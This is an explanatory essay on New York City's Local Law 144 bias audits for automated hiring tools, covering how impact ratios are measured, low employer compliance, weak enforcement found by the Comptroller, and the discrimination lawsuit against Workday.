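Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, show that both methods can miss large differences. In one of their examples, two groups have the same average and median, but one group's scores are more spread out. The table below applies this to two groups of equal size, each with normally distributed scores averaging 50. The standard deviation is 5 in group A and 15 in group B.

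| | Group A | Group B | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 40 | 97.7% | 74.8% | 0.76 |
| Score above 50 (the median) | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| Score above 60 | 2.3% | 25.2% | 0.09 |

The published audit would show a perfect ratio of 1. An employer that interviewed everyone who scored above 60 would interview candidates from group B at 11 times the rate of group A, while one that rejected only people who scored below 40 would favour group A.

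This also happens with real candidates. Filippi and colleagues obtained the scores that ten models at a recruitment company had given to 77,460 people. The company passed everyone who scored at least 50. For each model, the researchers compared the median method with this cut-off, once for sex and once for ethnicity, making 20 comparisons. In four of them, the two methods gave different results on whether a group's ratio fell below 0.8, and in three of those, the median method missed a disparity that appeared under the actual cut-off.

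Filippi and colleagues suggest averaging the impact ratio over every possible cut-off, or reporting the share of cut-offs at which it is at least 0.8. If an employer uses one fixed cut-off, calculating the ratio there would be simpler. But a software company's clients may all use different cut-offs, and each would then need to see how the ratio changes from one cut-off to another.

### What discrimination law requires after a low ratio

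American discrimination law uses the same comparison of selection rates, but only as the first step in a case. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) describes how courts handle claims of disparate impact, in which a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages a protected group and nobody has to prove intent. The rejected applicant first shows a disparity, such as the 40 men and 30 women. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it serves a legitimate business need, which in hiring means that the test relates to the job. Even then, the applicant can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative, a practice that would serve the employer equally well with a smaller disparity.

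Such alternatives are often available, because developers can usually build many models that are equally accurate overall but select different people. If another model predicted job performance just as well and passed 36 men and 34 women, its impact ratio would be 0.94. An employer that insisted on keeping the first model could be liable for discrimination, even though Local Law 144 would allow it to keep using that model and publish the 0.75 ratio every year.

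High accuracy and a small disparity are not enough to prove that an alternative model is better. Laufer and colleagues point out that a plaintiff could construct a rule that selects every successful person in the employer's old data and every applicant in its new data. The rule would be perfectly accurate on the old data and have no disparity on the new data, but no employer could use it. The researchers conclude that courts must judge whether a proposed model would reasonably be expected to work on future applicants. They also prove that finding a model with a smaller disparity can be computationally intractable in the worst case. This is unlikely to excuse employers in practice, because when the researchers tested random variations of a model on new data, some had smaller disparities, sometimes with no loss of accuracy.

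The city law therefore includes the first step of a discrimination case but not the questions about job performance and alternatives. However, federal law would not require an employer to justify the random tool either, because that requirement applies only after someone shows a disparity, and the random tool produces none.

### Whether the tools work

Narayanan considers validity the deeper problem in automated hiring. Software companies advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as he knows, none has let independent auditors test whether its product predicts job performance. He doubts that many of these products could predict it. Some infer personality from a recorded video interview, or from how long a candidate waits before popping a virtual balloon.

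The few outside tests Narayanan cites are discouraging. Journalists found that Retorio, a video analysis tool, gave much higher scores to the same video after they digitally added glasses to the candidate or a bookshelf to the background. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a reporter who answered an interview app's questions entirely in German and scored 6 out of 9 for her English. Narayanan calls such products "elaborate random number generators".

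Narayanan argues that these hiring tools do harm even if their errors fall equally on every group. Applicants have to perform for a machine and guess what will get a good result, and employers mostly demand this of people applying for low-paid work in shops and call centres. A fairness metric calculated for one tool cannot show that the burden falls mainly on people with lower incomes. Narayanan suspects that employers tolerate the tools because they save money, offer some legal protection and may be little worse than ordinary interviews, which also predict performance poorly.

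A product without a validity study may still work, and Narayanan's examples may come from the worst part of the market. *Null Compliance* says that simpler tools appear to be more common than personality tests and video analysis. Software that checks whether a nurse has a licence is probably reliable. But employers and applicants cannot tell good products from bad ones from an impact ratio, and vendors of bad products can use the audit in their advertising.

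The comparison with a random number generator also understates one risk. A tool that consistently marks candidates down for having a plain wall behind them would reject the same person at every employer that used it, whereas a random tool would give that person a new chance with each application.

### What an auditor can see

An auditor who could run the software could repeat the bookshelf test. Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors need at least the ability to submit inputs they choose and observe the results, even without seeing the code. They could then submit the same application under different names or with an employment gap removed. Local Law 144 does not require this access. Employers hire the auditors, but the software company usually holds the model and its training data, and neither the employer nor the auditor typically has direct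 access to them.

Auditors therefore depend on the data they receive. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino note that the law sets no rules for where the data must come from or how recent they must be. They suspected from the mix of groups in some published audits that the applicants were not from New York. They recommend that regulators themselves run a small random sample of the audited systems, to discourage companies from submitting misleading records.

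Auditors may also leave out any category that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. Small groups produce noisy ratios, but the cutoff is a share of applicants rather than a number of people. With a million applicants, an auditor could leave out a group of 19,000 people, which is more than enough for a reliable estimate. Native Americans and Pacific Islanders are among the groups auditors are most likely to omit.

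### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

Few employers published audit reports or notices to candidates. In *NYC AI Audit Law*, Fleischer-Black found audit results from five companies in September 2023, about two months after enforcement began. For *Null Compliance*, 155 students then acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5 per cent) and notices to candidates from 13 (3 per cent).

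These numbers look especially low beside employer surveys. *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (Claims Journal, 2026) cites surveys in which more than 80 per cent of American employers said they use AI in hiring. Many of those uses, such as scheduling interviews, fall outside the law. Some employers may also have sent their notices by email, and others may not have known about the law. An outsider cannot tell a firm that is breaking the law from one that does not need an audit. Because of this problem, which the researchers call "null compliance", they could measure how many employers had complied but not how many had failed to.

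Nearly all the published impact ratios were above 0.8. This could mean that most of the tools select groups at similar rates, or that employers with bad results kept them private. Suppose 100 employers audit their tools and 20 find a ratio below 0.8. If those 20 don't publish their results and 10 of the other 80 do, every published ratio will be at least 0.8.

Employers have a strong incentive to behave this way. The highest daily fine, charged every day for a year, comes to $547,500, and a discrimination suit can cost far more. An employer that publishes a low ratio gives rejected applicants the evidence they need to sue. The law doesn't protect employers from such suits in return for honest disclosure. That protection might lead to more audits, but it would also weaken the claims of people a tool had treated unlawfully.

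### The Comptroller's findings and the city's response

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller called the system "ineffective". The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed bias audits from 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems when they reviewed the same companies. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these potential problems concerned audit quality, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers posted the results.

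All 32 companies were already known to have published an audit, because the department took their names from work by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. The review therefore found potential problems among employers that had at least tried to comply, and it did not cover companies that had published nothing.

For those, the department relied mainly on complaints, and it received only two about hiring tools in the period, according to Hoodline (2026). The Comptroller's staff tried complaining through the city's 311 line, and three-quarters of their calls never reached the department. An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer. The line would have limited value even if every call reached the department, because rejected applicants rarely know whether software influenced the decision or whether the law covers it.

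The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. The first point is weak because the department had hardly looked for violations. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to route complaints properly, check audits more carefully and consult the city's technology office. It declined to investigate why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints. *Null Compliance* says that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the department has that power.

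The city's general approach has since become tougher. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the department more money and staff, and that it has a new research and analytics division. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and has made algorithmic decisions one of his priorities. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* describes a speech in which he emphasised enforcing existing laws on AI. In May 2026, a city council bill proposed a separate office to take complaints about AI and recommend enforcement. None of these steps changes which tools Local Law 144 covers or what an audit measures, and it is unclear whether the department has yet fined anyone under the law.

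### The lawsuit against Workday

In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many large employers use to screen applicants. He alleges that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). He also says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before the employers considered him, according to Hale's *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (2026).

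In 2024, the judge, Rita Lin, refused to dismiss the case. On June 22, 2026, she let most of the plaintiffs' later additions proceed. She ruled that California's discrimination law can protect applicants outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She also kept a claim that the software rejects people for "proxy indicators" of disability or illness, such as gaps in their employment history. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not added it properly. Workday says the accusations are false, that its tools look only at qualifications and do not make hiring decisions, and that it tests them rigorously to make sure they do not harm protected groups.

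The ruling settles which claims can continue, and no court has yet decided whether Workday discriminated. But the case covers several things the city's audits leave out. It addresses the software company's liability as well as the decisions made with its product. It includes age and disability, while the audits cover only sex, race and ethnicity. It also involves particular people who were turned down for particular jobs and could receive compensation if they win, whereas fines under Local Law 144 go to the city.

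Metrics would still matter in such a trial, because the plaintiffs have to show that the software disadvantaged a group. The court could then hear evidence about why it did and what each person lost. But the case has taken three years to get this far, and Claims Journal notes that few people have sued over these tools, partly because many do not know when an employer has used one. Better compliance with the city's notice requirement would let more of them know.

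Applicants can also expect less help from the federal government. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing the rules on disparate impact. That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles complaints about discrimination at work, moved to close complaints based on disparate impact. Congress has not repealed the rule for employment, so people can still sue, but they have to gather the evidence without the agency's help. This makes a published impact ratio more useful to them than it was in 2023, and gives employers more reason to withhold one.

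### Disclosure as a first step

No study shows that the law has made hiring in New York fairer. *Null Compliance* concludes that it is impossible to know whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor. Too few employers have published results to track selection rates over time, and the published ratios describe who passed the software's screening, not who was hired.

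The law's defenders can answer that it has never been properly tested. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino criticize the law but still call it "an important step" towards standard independent audits. It has created a market for auditors and made public some information that employers used to keep private. Public comparisons have also led companies to improve their products before, as the audits of face analysis software did. On this view, the poor results come from weak enforcement, and the choice of metric is a detail that the city can improve later.

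Weak enforcement explains many of the law's problems. An active department could have demanded records from silent employers and corrected faulty audits, and a central public register would let people compare products as they could compare Microsoft with IBM. But enforcement alone would not reach the firm that gives its résumé score a weight of 33 per cent, because the department's rules exclude it. It also would not expose a tool that chooses at random. Even if every employer in the city published a flawless audit, applicants would know how evenly each tool selects between groups but not whether it can recognise a good worker. Most could not realistically avoid the worse employers anyway. The city could require evidence of validity alongside the impact ratio, which would address the metric's main fault while keeping the disclosure that its defenders value.

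Other states have not copied the audits. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, report that since January 2026 Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, and from using postcodes as a stand-in for protected traits. The ban regulates discriminatory outcomes directly, although someone still has to detect them. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, draws on New York's but requires a written notice instead of an audit. Courts there may consider an employer's bias testing when judging a discrimination claim. Legislators dropped an earlier requirement for employers to give the main reasons for a rejection, so applicants will learn which product assessed them and what data it used, but not why they were rejected.
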